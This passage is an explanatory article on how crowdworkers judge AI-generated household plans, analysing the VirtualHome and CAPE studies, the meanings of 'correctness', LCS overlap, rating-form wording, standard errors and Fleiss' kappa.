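# Crowdsourced human evaluation of AI-generated plans

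## What a plan is, and what it means to call one correct

Crowdsourced human evaluation of AI-generated plans is a method for measuring how well an AI system can plan. Researchers give the system a task such as "make breakfast", have it write out the steps, and pay people on the internet to say whether those steps would accomplish the task. The system's score is the share of favourable answers. The method spread in the early 2020s, when large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text, began to write believable instructions for almost any everyday activity. No software could properly check such instructions, so researchers had people read them and judge whether they would work.

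Raters (also called annotators or crowdworkers) judge the plans, and the quality they judge is usually called correctness. That term covers at least four different properties, and a plan can easily have one and lack another.

### The parts of a plan

A plan is an ordered list of steps that should take an agent from a starting situation to a goal. Suppose a household robot is in the living room with nothing in its hand, the milk is in a closed fridge, and the goal is for the robot to be holding the milk. One plan is to walk to the fridge, open it and grab the milk. Every step has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which become true afterward. Grabbing the milk requires an open fridge and a free hand, and its effect is that the milk is in the robot's hand. If the plan left out opening the fridge, the robot couldn't grab the milk, but a person who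 read "walk to the fridge, grab the milk" might not notice the missing step.

Computer scientists have described actions in this way since 1971, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed the planning program STRIPS. The format makes automatic checking possible. A plan validator starts with a list of the facts that hold at the beginning. It goes through the steps in order, checking that each step's preconditions are on the list and then updating the list with the step's effects. The plan works if no step fails and the goal is on the list at the end. But someone must first describe the starting facts, the actions and the goal correctly for the particular person or robot that will carry out the plan. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) tested plans on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with one arm. Because Spot has only one arm, already holding something can block its next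 action when it would not block a person with two hands.

This scheme works well for "the robot holds the milk" but badly for "make breakfast", which would first require someone to decide what counts as breakfast, for whom, and whether it has to reach the table.

### VirtualHome

In *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) set out to collect household plans detailed enough for a robot, and built a simulated home in which an animated character could act them out. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker thought up a common activity that began in a given room, named it and described it in ordinary language. Workers then translated the descriptions into "programs", the VirtualHome word for plans, by fitting together blocks in an interface adapted from Scratch, a tool for teaching children to code. The 2,821 programs collected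 have an average of 11.6 steps. Each step names an action and, usually, one or more objects. A program for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit on it, watch the television.

The 2018 collection used 75 kinds of action, but the simulator could animate only the 12 most frequent. When Huang, Abbeel and colleagues had language models write plans for VirtualHome in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), the simulator supported 42 kinds of action. That is still a small set for running a household. It includes "scrub", "squeeze" and "greet" but nothing for cooking, folding or painting, even though one of the study's tasks was "Paint ceiling".

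### Four senses of "correct"

In the most lenient sense, a correct plan is a plausible one, meaning that it sounds sensible. Puig and colleagues give an example of how one person would explain watching television to another: "Switch on the television, and watch it from the sofa." No listener would object that this leaves out picking up the remote control and sitting down, because listeners fill in both steps without thinking.

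A complete plan must also contain every step the task needs. The number of steps depends on who will carry them out. Huang and colleagues assume that the robot has a controller that can turn "grab cup" into arm movements, so a complete plan may stop at that level of detail. Puig and colleagues told their workers to include every step, even those that common sense would supply. To check the results, they sampled 100 programs and asked five Mechanical Turk workers to rate whether each was complete, lacked minor steps (such as walking to a chair before sitting in it) or lacked important ones (such as filling a glass before drinking). By these ratings, 64% were complete, 28% lacked minor steps and 8% lacked important ones.

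Other people judged that more than a third of the human plans fell short. Researchers have since used the same collection for reference plans, the human-written plans with which they compare a model's. A model that matches these is therefore not perfect, and one that beats them may only have left out less. The interface partly explains the shortcomings. Huang and colleagues point out that the people who wrote the programs had to use a fixed set of actions and a strict syntax, while a language model that writes freely does not.

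Executability means that an agent can perform every step in a particular environment. In the 2022 study, this requires two things. The environment must be able to parse each step, which rules out "microwave the chocolate milk" in VirtualHome, where neither the verb nor the object maps onto anything precise. Each step must also respect common-sense constraints, such as not taking milk out of a closed fridge. A plan can meet both requirements without achieving its purpose. A program that sends the agent wandering around the house is highly executable, and Puig and colleagues remark that an empty program is too. In one human-written VirtualHome program for "Brush teeth", the agent goes to the bathroom, finds and grabs the toothpaste, and finds and grabs the toothbrush, but the program ends before any brushing.

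Success, finally, means that the plan achieved its goal when carried out. It depends on the circumstances as well as the text of the plan. The plan that omits opening the fridge will succeed if the fridge is already open, and a flawless plan will fail if the milk has run out. A simulator can test success only against the parts of the world it models. In one animation that Puig and colleagues show, for example, the character uses the toilet fully clothed.

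A rater who reads only a list of steps can judge plausibility directly. They can also judge completeness if they read slowly and distrust their own habit of filling gaps. They can only predict executability and success, because they don't see the plan carried out and have to guess what the environment is like.

### Why open-ended tasks have no answer key

People can do the same household task in many ways, so a marker can't look up a single right plan as they could the answer to an arithmetic problem. The VirtualHome collection contains 69 programs for making coffee and 128 for watching television, and they differ a good deal because people keep their cups in different places and like their coffee in different ways. The workers' 42 programs for "clean" had almost nothing in common.

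The starting situation is also missing. Huang and colleagues give the example of ordering pizza. A language model may assume that the agent is already sitting at a computer, and go straight to finding a pizza shop and checking out the cart. A person writing for VirtualHome might have the agent walk to a computer, switch it on and type on the keyboard, because that is about as close to ordering a pizza as the simulator allows. Each plan is reasonable from its own starting point, and the words "order pizza" do not specify which starting point applies.

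One way around this would be to run the model's plan and a human plan in the simulator and check whether the home ends up in the same state. Huang and colleagues considered this but rejected it because it requires a fixed starting state for each task, which many open-ended tasks lack. Raman and colleagues did compute such a score in VirtualHome, comparing the attributes of objects (where a thing is, whether it is open or switched on) after each plan. The ten planning methods they compared all scored between 94% and 97%, while raters accepted between about 23% and 50% of the plans, depending on the method. The scores were probably this high and close together because most objects in a house stay the same whatever the plan does, so even a useless plan scores high.

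### Longest common subsequence

The usual automatic substitute for human judgement in this work is the longest common subsequence, or LCS. It is the longest series of steps that appears in both of two plans in the same order, with gaps allowed. To turn it into a score between 0 and 1, researchers divide its length by the length of the longer plan:

overlap(A, B) = LCS(A, B) / max(length of A, length of B)

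Suppose the five-step television program above is the reference. A second plan has the agent walk to the sofa, sit down, grab the remote control, switch on the television and watch it. The longest series of steps the two share is walking to the sofa, sitting on it and watching, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. A third plan copies the reference but omits "switch on the television". Its four steps all match, so the overlap is 4/5, or 0.8. The third plan scores higher than the second, even though the second works and the third never switches on the television.

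Real programs overlap much less than these toy ones. Puig and colleagues averaged the overlap across all pairs of human programs for a task and got 0.40 for watching television, 0.26 for making coffee, 0.08 for folding laundry and 0.04 for cleaning. Huang and colleagues also compared human programs for the same task and found a maximum of 0.489. Since people do not get near 1 either, a model that scores 0.3 is much closer to human performance than it looks. Most tasks in the collection also have only one human program, so a model that chooses another good method has nothing to match.

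Huang and colleagues use the measure in place of human evaluation, which is too expensive to repeat for every comparison, and they cite the 2018 study as evidence that the two correlate. That evidence is limited. Puig and colleagues had five workers judge each of 40 animated activities against a detailed description, and the workers' scores broadly followed the overlap-based accuracy. But all 40 had an accuracy of at least 0.5, which is higher than two people reached when writing from the same task name alone, so the study did not test whether a plan at 0.30 is better than one at 0.20.

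### How crowd platforms work

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which supplied human raters for both the 2018 and the 2022 study, was a marketplace where requesters, such as research groups, posted small self-contained tasks and workers chose which ones to do in a web browser. A requester could have several workers answer the same question independently, and could restrict a task to workers from certain places or with a good record. Workers were paid once the requester approved the work or a time limit passed.

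Requesters set the pay themselves. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* lists a fee of 20% on top of that pay, and another 20% for tasks that needed ten or more workers. At ten cents a judgement, nine opinions on a plan cost $1.08 and ten cost $1.40, which gave requesters a small reason to limit panel size. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* reports that the platform once connected more than 500,000 workers with tasks. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), so nobody can now repeat the early studies on their original platform.

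Raman and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a London-based company founded in 2014 that focuses on research. Participants answer questions about themselves when they join, and researchers can use more than 300 filters to choose whom to invite. The company verifies identities and runs over 110 checks on the quality of responses, including some for answers written by a language model. It requires researchers to pay at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. Prolific says participants pick a study from a list and click through to the researcher's own survey site, and the researcher then reviews the submission and either pays for it or, in some cases, rejects it.

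### Reliability and validity

Researchers ask several people to judge each plan because any one person may be careless or eccentric. If the answers agree, the measurement is reliable, meaning that repeated judgements of the same plan give the same result. Reliable judgements may still not be valid, because they may not measure what their users think they measure.

A survey can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In an example from *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, most people believe that Los Angeles is west of Reno, Nevada, although Reno is farther west. Repeating the survey would produce the same wrong majority, and a larger sample would only make the result look firmer. Pooling opinions works when people make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, as *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict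 group performance* explains, but it doesn't remove a mistake that everybody shares.

Raters can agree about a plan because they all make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small early language model, would answer the task "Go to sleep" with the single step "Go to bed", and that raters sometimes missed failures of this kind. The raters may have skipped over the missing common-sense steps just as the model had. If they all mentally fill in the same missing steps, they will agree with one another, and Fleiss' kappa, the usual statistic for agreement among several raters, cannot distinguish this from agreement on a correct judgment.

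## The 2022 household-plan study, from question to score

In 2022, Huang and colleagues asked whether a language model that had learned only from text already knew enough about everyday activities to direct a robot. In their study, raters accepted more of the best model's plans than of plans written by people. Whether this means the model planned better than people depends on the wording of the question, the number of raters, and how the people had to write their plans.

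### How the models wrote their plans

Huang and colleagues set aside 88 of the 292 tasks in the VirtualHome collection for testing. For each one, they gave the model a short text containing a different task, a human-written plan for that task, and then the name of the test task. The model's continuation of the text was its plan. It had no training in household planning beyond the example, and it received no information about the home or whether a step had worked. The VirtualHome workers had also had to imagine the home they were planning for.

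The largest model in the study was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. When GPT-3 wrote freely, VirtualHome could run few of its plans, because the simulator accepts only a fixed set of actions and objects. Huang and colleagues therefore added a translation procedure, which they describe on their project page. A smaller language model converts each step GPT-3 writes, and each action the simulator allows, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The program replaces the step with the allowed action whose numbers are most similar, and GPT-3 writes the next step from there. The procedure also chooses the example at the start of the text by looking for a task that resembles the new one.

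Translation can lose part of the meaning. Gramopadhye and Szafir (2022) built on the same procedure in *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*. For the task "Shampoo hair", a model generated "grab a shampoo bottle and get in the shower". The instruction is sensible, but it combines two actions, and no single action in VirtualHome matches it.

Huang and colleagues called their plans "low-level" in the preprint's abstract and "mid-level" in the version they published at ICML, a machine-learning conference. "Mid-level" is more accurate, since the plans leave arm movements to the robot's controller.

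### What the form asked

Ten Mechanical Turk workers judged the plans in a Google form, answering yes or no for each. Huang and colleagues shuffled the plans, mixed in human-written ones for the same tasks, and did not tell the raters where any plan came from. This kept raters from favouring people or machines on principle, although the two kinds looked different. GPT-3 wrote ordinary English, while the human plans used VirtualHome's small, rather stiff vocabulary.

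The meaning of a "yes" depended heavily on the instructions at the top of the form, which asked raters to judge whether the task could be completed "in any reasonable scenario". "Any" can mean "at least one" or "every", and the two readings can lead to different verdicts. For example, the plan from the previous section that grabs the milk from the fridge without opening the door works only if somebody has left the fridge open. It therefore passes on the first reading but fails on the second. Most people would probably choose the first reading, which invites them to look for circumstances in which the plan would succeed.

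Huang and colleagues also told raters that there was "no correct answer" and that they should go with their first intuition. Both instructions are understandable in a long questionnaire about open-ended tasks. A rater who judged only GPT-3's free plans, its translated plans and the human ones would have had 264 plans to read. But a rater who relies on first impressions is more likely to judge whether a plan sounds right and overlook missing preconditions. And if there is no correct answer, a rater who overlooks the closed fridge has not made a mistake, and the researchers have no basis for overruling them.

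Finally, raters were to set their own standard and keep to it. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, since a strict rater will be strict with every method, but the percentage itself depends on how strict the ten raters were. GPT-3's score has a standard error of 6.42 percentage points, which estimates how far the average would typically move if another ten similar raters did the work. Multiplying by the square root of ten gives a standard deviation of about 20 points among individual raters. With an average near 78%, it would not have been unusual for one rater to accept 58% of GPT-3's plans and another 98%.

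*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which asks raters for their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a standard the researchers have written down. The researchers gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. Another group applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third group got only a short definition and reached 0.15. Hate speech is a more divisive subject than making coffee, so the figures don't carry over to plans, but the third group's result suggests that people fall back on their personal views when a definition is brief. Huang and colleagues collected raters' own views and reported the average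 as "correctness", which sounds like the result of applying a standard.

The form gave raters one firm rule about plans that merely reworded the request: "simply restating the task does not mean completing it."

### The scores

| Plans | Share of "yes" answers | Executable in VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, writing freely | 77.86% | 7.79% |
| GPT-3, translated | 66.13% | 73.05% |
| Written by people | 70.05% | 100% |

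The middle column is an average over raters and tasks, so a score of 77.86% does not mean that 77.86% of the plans were correct. Ten raters could produce that score whether they agreed about every plan or about few of them. The share of plans that count as correct changes if 70% of the raters must accept a plan, as Huang and colleagues require in a separate analysis.

Ten raters and 88 tasks should produce 880 answers for each method, but no whole number of "yes" answers out of 880 gives 77.86% (685 would be 77.84%, and 686 would be 77.95%) or 70.05%. Perhaps a few answers were missing, or the raters did not all judge the same plans. The paper does not explicitly say that the same ten people judged every method, which matters for the comparison with people.

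### Did GPT-3 plan better than people?

Huang and colleagues wrote in the paper that the largest model's plans surpassed the human ones in correctness. On their project page they call the two "comparable", which fits the numbers better.

The gap is 7.8 points. Since the human score has a standard error of its own, 5.44 points, the uncertainty of the gap combines both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models tested on the same questions, and it works equally well for two sets of plans judged by the same raters:

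SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If different people had judged the two sets, r would be 0 and the standard error of the gap would be √(6.42² + 5.44²), or about 8.4 points, which is larger than the gap. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls even a gap slightly larger than its standard error very weak evidence, because chance alone produces a gap that large 32% of the time when there is no real difference. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 9 points in favour of people to 24 points in favour of GPT-3.

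But the same raters seem to have judged all the methods, so r is probably well above 0. A lenient rater accepts more of everything, especially when told to keep to one standard. Subtracting each rater's score for the human plans from the same rater's score for GPT-3 removes the effect of leniency and leaves the rater's preference. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls to about 6 points, which is still too large for the gap to be statistically significant. The gap becomes significant by the usual test when r reaches about 0.79, but the usual cutoff is too loose for only ten raters, and r would need to be closer to 0.85. Correlations that high are possible among people who each keep to their own standard, so a paired test might have supported the claim. The averages and standard errors in the paper are not enough to run one.

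A paired test across raters would still ignore the variation between tasks. The standard errors cover only the ten raters, but the claim is about household tasks in general, and another 88 tasks would have given different scores. If all raters had agreed about every plan, the choice of tasks would by itself have added an error of about 4.4 points to GPT-3's score and 4.9 to the human score, raising the standard error of the gap from 8.4 to 10.7. The 10.7 is an upper limit, because the raters did disagree and some tasks are presumably easy for both the model and people, which makes the two scores move together.

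Studies of this size often cannot reliably detect an 8-point gap. The 2020 paper *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* simulated human evaluations of generated text, with items that varied in quality and raters who varied in strictness. The most common design at a leading language-technology conference in 2019 had three workers rate 100 items. Under typical conditions, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more on a 100-point scale. Detecting a 5-point gap took ten or more ratings per item even when the ratings varied little. Huang and colleagues had ten raters, which was a lot by the standards of the field, but the gap was only 8 points and their raters varied a great deal.

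### The people in the comparison

Even if the gap were real, it would still be a comparison with a particular group of people working under particular constraints. Mechanical Turk workers wrote the human plans, though Huang and colleagues call them "human experts" on the project page. According to Puig and colleagues, most had no programming experience, and they learned to use the block interface from a tutorial. More qualified workers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, checked the results afterward.

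Many of these workers were translating someone else's description, which the raters never saw, so a plan could match the description but look odd beside the task name alone. Workers could write an action in their own words if it was not on the list, but Puig and colleagues discarded the programs that contained such actions. The remaining programs used only listed actions, whether those were what the worker wanted or just the closest available.

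GPT-3 had no such trouble when writing freely, since it could write a step about painting for "Paint ceiling." Some of its sample plans in the paper's appendix end by restating the task, while some of the human ones stop before the main action. One human program for brushing teeth ends with the toothbrush in the agent's hand. A quick reader can easily miss a restated task, because the last line names what was supposed to happen, but a missing main action is much easier to notice. The form's warning about restated tasks should have helped, but it required raters to decide whether a final step was a real action or the task restated, and a step like "Brush teeth" could be either.

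It is fairer to compare the human plans in the table with GPT-3's translated ones, since both use only actions that VirtualHome allows. This reverses the order, with the human plans 3.9 points ahead, but the gap is even further from significance than the other. The comparison is still not quite like-for-like, because people could choose their blocks with the whole task in mind, while the translation program replaced GPT-3's steps one at a time. The table also lacks a comparison with plans that people wrote in free English for the same 88 tasks.

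### Short plans that raters let through

The "Go to bed" plan that raters sometimes accepted was typical of small models such as GPT-2, which often wrote very short plans or only rephrased the task. Huang and colleagues warned that these models' scores were therefore higher than their plans deserved.

GPT-3's score may not have been inflated in the same way, since the larger model usually did more than rephrase the task. But the raters and instructions were the same, and any habit of filling in missing steps would carry over to longer plans. It would raise the human score too, because human plans also leave out steps. Whether it favoured one side depends on which omissions raters notice. I don't know which those are, but a researcher could find out by deleting a necessary step from both kinds of plan and counting how often raters object.

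### Accepted plans that could not run

The difference between approval and executability is too large for any of these doubts to remove. Raters said yes to GPT-3's free plans 78% of the time, but VirtualHome could run only 8% of them. Even if raters had accepted every plan that could run, about nine in ten of their "yes" answers would have gone to plans that could not. Some of those plans failed only because the simulator did not recognise a word, so failure does not prove that a plan was bad, and researchers still disagree about what such results mean for a model's ability to plan. The results do show that a rater's "yes" is a poor guide to whether a given machine can carry out the plan.

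Translation's effect on executability is just as clear. Executability rose from 7.79% to 73.05% with no further training of GPT-3, a difference of more than ten standard errors even on cautious assumptions about how much the tasks vary. Huang and colleagues also report that the share of "yes" answers fell by 11.7 points, and they describe the result as a trade-off between executability and correctness. The evidence for a fall in correctness is weaker. Assuming the two scores are independent, the fall is at most 1.8 standard errors, even before adding any uncertainty in the translated score. The shampoo example makes it plausible that translation loses meaning, but ten raters could not measure the size of that loss with any precision.

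The study also supports a more modest version of its main claim. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-3's free plans runs from about 65% to 90%, so similar raters answering the same question would very probably accept well over half of them. That was new in 2022 for a model that had seen one example and had no training in housework. Huang and colleagues reported the two scores separately because, as they acknowledged, they had no single measure of a good plan and knew of no way to compute whether an open-ended plan made sense.

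### "Correctness" after 2022

Later researchers kept the two terms but often changed what they measured. Raman and colleagues stayed close to the original and had five Prolific raters give each plan a yes or no. Gramopadhye and Szafir replaced the raters with the simulator. They ran each generated plan as far as it would go, ran a human plan for the same task, and listed what each plan changed in the home. Their correctness score is the number of changes the two plans share, divided by the number that either plan made. They averaged this ratio over changes to objects and changes to the relations between objects. The score ignores whatever stayed the same, so it avoids the problem that gave Raman and colleagues' ten methods nearly identical scores.

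This scale has its own problem with short plans. Gramopadhye and Szafir reran the 2022 method with a version of GPT-2 and got a correctness score of 33.3%, against 49.0% for their improved method. But when they used the smallest GPT-2 in the improved method, its plans averaged 1.04 steps, shared almost no steps with the human plans, and still scored 33.4%. A score of about a third on this scale may therefore mean very little, and it certainly cannot be compared with a third of raters saying yes.

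Other groups specified the goal in advance. *Tree-Planner* (2023) used 71 VirtualHome tasks with annotator-written end conditions, counted a plan as successful only if it met all of them, and included the 2022 method among its baselines. *VECSR* (2025) kept the terms correctness and executability, but judged correctness by comparing the final state of the home with the state a human plan produces. In *CausGround* (2026), an agent works through 75 household tasks in the simulator, with reference plans of 3 to 22 actions, and can adjust as it goes. *TaskGround* (2026) gives models a description of the complete household, which GPT-3 never had, but asking them directly for a list of actions still gives brittle results.

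## How far raters agree about the same plan

The same share of "yes" answers can come from raters who agree about every plan or about very few, so researchers also measure how often raters agree about the same plan. In *CAPE*, Raman and colleagues reported this agreement for every planning method they tested. In their robot experiment, raters agreed most about the lowest-scoring method, while agreement about the highest-scoring method was close to chance.

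### Raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer. Five raters form ten pairs. If four accept a plan and one rejects it, six of the ten pairs agree, so raw agreement is only 60% even though 80% of the raters accepted it. A three-to-two vote gives 40%, the lowest possible with five raters on a yes/no question.

Some of this agreement would occur even if nobody read the plans. If a proportion p of all answers are "yes", two people answering at random at that rate would both say yes with probability p² and both say no with probability (1 − p)². The sum of the two is the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, set out in detail, is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the raters achieved:

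kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose five raters judge two batches of four plans:

| | Yes votes for plans 1 to 4 | Agreement on each plan | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed batch | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Poor batch | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.6, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

In the mixed batch, 10 of the 20 answers are "yes", so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The raters agree just as often about the poor batch, but only 2 of its 20 answers are "yes". People answering at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time, so kappa is below zero.

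A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Raman and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but with five raters kappa can fall to −0.25, which happens if each plan is accepted by exactly two of the five.

Other studies use related measures. Cohen's kappa applies the same correction to exactly two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing answers, and with rating scales as well as categories. The intraclass correlation, used mostly for numerical scores, is roughly the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the items. For yes/no verdicts, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, consider Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha the most flexible choices.

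Researchers often describe kappa values in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Moons and Vandervieren point out that the scale is based on its inventors' personal experience and stays the same regardless of the number of raters, categories and items.

### How *CAPE* collected its votes

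*CAPE* was designed to let a language model repair a plan while a robot was carrying it out. Raman and colleagues built on Huang and colleagues' translation procedure. If a precondition for a translated step was missing, their system sent the model an error message and asked for a corrective step. The message ranged from "Task Failed" to an explanation of what was wrong. In some versions the model also saw three examples of errors with their corrections, and two versions used a new formula for choosing the replacement action.

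They compared these versions with three other methods. The first was the original 2022 method, which ignores errors. The second, re-sampling, tries other similar actions until one works but gives the model no information about what went wrong. The third was SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues introduced in 2022. It scores each action by the probability the language model assigns to it and whether the robot can currently perform it, then picks the highest-scoring action.

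Raman and colleagues had five Prolific raters judge each plan. If the agent could not perform a step, the raters saw the plan only up to that point. The researchers considered this fairer because a plan that reads well but gets stuck should not receive credit for later steps.

An example from an earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting* (2022), illustrates the effect. For "Put away groceries", the 2022 method produced a plan to walk to the kitchen, walk to the fridge, open it and put the groceries inside. The last step failed because the agent had never picked up the groceries. Many readers would accept the full plan, filling in the missing step without noticing. Hardly anyone would accept the plan without the failed step, because it ends with opening the fridge and never mentions groceries.

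In the workshop paper, Raman and colleagues scored the plans in both complete and truncated form, with four experimenters as raters. On complete plans, the 2022 method scored 46.12%, ahead of all five alternatives. On truncated plans, which left out the steps that could not be performed, it scored 36.08%, behind two of the new methods at 41.76%.

### The kappas in *CAPE*

In VirtualHome, kappa ranged from 0.33 to 0.51 across the ten methods. Raman and colleagues call this moderate agreement, although four methods fall in the "fair" band of the usual scale. Kappa and the share of "yes" answers together imply that pairs of raters agreed between about 68% and 81% of the time.

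The robot experiment used Spot on six tasks in two settings, which makes twelve plans for each method. Here kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.71. The formula for kappa can be turned round to recover the raw agreement:

observed agreement = chance agreement + kappa × (1 − chance agreement)

For re-sampling, 13.33% of answers were "yes", so chance agreement was 0.1333² + 0.8667², or about 0.77. With a kappa of 0.71, observed agreement was 0.77 + 0.71 × 0.23, or about 93%. The same calculation for six of the ten methods gives:

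| Method on the robot | Yes votes out of 60 | Kappa | Chance agreement | Observed agreement | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-sampling | 8 | 0.71 | 77% | 93% | 4.6 |
| 2022 method | 10 | 0.28 | 72% | 80% | 2.4 |
| SayCan | 17 | 0.26 | 59% | 70% | 6.8 |
| *CAPE*, cause of error explained | 19 | 0.11 | 57% | 61% | 6.3 |
| The same, with examples | 27 | 0.23 | 51% | 62% | 11.7 |
| The same, with examples and new formula | 30 | 0.12 | 50% | 56% | 11.3 |

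Half the votes on the winning method, shown in the last row, were favourable. Two raters who read the same plan agreed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. (Thirty "yes" votes across twelve plans with five raters each can't give exactly 0.12. The nearest possible values are 0.10 and 0.13, so the true agreement rate was probably 55% or 57%.) Five people tossing coins over twelve plans would agree at least this often about one time in ten. The raters showed little sign of agreeing on which plans worked, so the 50% can't be taken to mean that six of the twelve did.

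A likely reason is that failed plans were short and obviously unfinished, while the better ones were long enough for raters to disagree about. The sample plans in the appendix to *CAPE* show the difference. For the task "Receive credit card", the 2022 method's plan consists of walking to the home office. The corrected plan adds going to a cabinet, opening it and taking out a credit card. The one-step plan clearly fails, but whether the longer one succeeds depends on whether "receive" means fetching a card from a cabinet or getting one from a bank.

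*From Variance to Invariance* (2026) found the same imbalance among annotators who judged whether news articles were about inflation. They agreed unanimously on 77% of the articles that most of them labelled unrelated, but on only about 20% of those that most labelled related and 32% of those that most labelled as mainly about inflation's causes.

### Rankings that rest on a few votes

All ten robot percentages correspond to whole numbers of votes out of 60, as expected with five raters for each of twelve plans. The VirtualHome percentages all fit 270 votes, or five raters for each of 54 plans. This is slightly more than the expected 50 plans, since Raman and colleagues say they sent half of their 100 tasks to raters.

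Some of the differences look small when counted in votes. The best VirtualHome method received 134 "yes" votes and the runner-up 131, while the top two robot methods received 30 and 27. Raman and colleagues conclude that more specific error messages improve the plans, but in VirtualHome the three levels of detail, tested without examples, received 111, 114 and 115 votes. On the robot, the same three versions received 11, 12 and 19, which is better evidence for the claim but comes from only twelve plans.

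The votes also provide less information than the same number of independent votes would, because once one rater has rejected a plan, another is more likely to reject it. A standard correction for five raters divides the number of votes by 1 + 4 × kappa. For the best VirtualHome method, 270 votes are then equivalent to about 105 independent ones, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The top two methods are three votes apart, or 1.1 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. But the lead over SayCan, 134 votes to 78, looks reliable because it is about 21 points, more than three times its own standard error.

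The robot comparison with SayCan is weaker evidence. Raman and colleagues report that *CAPE* improved correctness by 76.49%, which is the relative increase from 17 votes to 30. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 if the two scores are treated as independent. That makes the result borderline, and the twelve plans cover only six tasks, which adds further uncertainty.

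### Lopsided verdicts and low kappas

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly all the verdicts go the same way, as in the poor batch above. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear with two raters once one of the two outcomes accounts for more than 60% of cases. It also occurs in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, yet their kappas ranged from 0.565 to 1.

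When verdicts are lopsided, a single vote can also change kappa substantially. Re-sampling's eight "yes" votes can produce a kappa of 0.71 only if two plans received four each and the other ten received none. If one of those eight votes had been a "no", kappa would have been 0.60. Raman and colleagues write in *CAPE* that raters unanimously considered the re-sampling plans failures, but this distribution means that they did so for only ten plans, and that four out of five raters accepted each of the other two.

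Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays closer to raw agreement when most verdicts are the same. Gwet objects that kappa's estimate of chance agreement treats every rating as if it might have been random. According to Moons and Vandervieren, Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the items are all much alike. Both arguments apply to plans. Raw agreement estimates how often a second rater would confirm a verdict, while kappa shows whether raters can tell the good plans in a batch from the bad ones, which is hard to judge if the batch contains almost no good plans.

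The paradox does not explain the low kappa of *CAPE*'s best robot method, because the verdicts on that method were split exactly in half. Kraemer's argument might explain it. If all twelve plans were about equally good, even careful raters would have agreed little more often than chance predicts. A researcher could check this by adding a few plans that clearly work and a few that clearly don't. If kappa still stayed low, the problem would lie with the raters or the question.

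### High agreement without accuracy

Geijer, Båth and Wessman note in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) that neither kappa nor Krippendorff's alpha separates systematic bias from random error, so a mistake that all the raters make still counts as agreement.

In the workshop paper, adding the new formula raised kappa from 0.65 to 0.94 but left the share of plans judged correct at 41.76%. Kappa measures the consistency of the raters, so the rise means that they agreed more often about which plans to accept, although they accepted no more of them than before. Raman and colleagues misread it as showing that the plans were correct "with much greater consistency". With Prolific raters in *CAPE*, the formula instead lowered kappa in VirtualHome, from 0.45 to 0.35 without examples and from 0.41 to 0.39 with them.

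The four experimenters' kappas ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, all higher than the Prolific raters' 0.33 to 0.51. People who work on the same project may share an understanding of what counts as a finished task, which would raise agreement without making their verdicts more accurate. But the two studies used different plans, and Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing kappas across studies except in broad terms.

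Raters can give the same answer even when they interpret the text differently. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) examines a task in which people read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first. Annotators also had to explain their answers, and on about 13% of the items, some chose the same label for different readings of the text. A yes/no form about plans would record such raters as agreeing.

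### Careless mistakes and reasonable differences

Low agreement is just as ambiguous, since raters may disagree because some of them were careless or because they have different but defensible views. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling errors into three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + lasting tendency of the rater + momentary lapse

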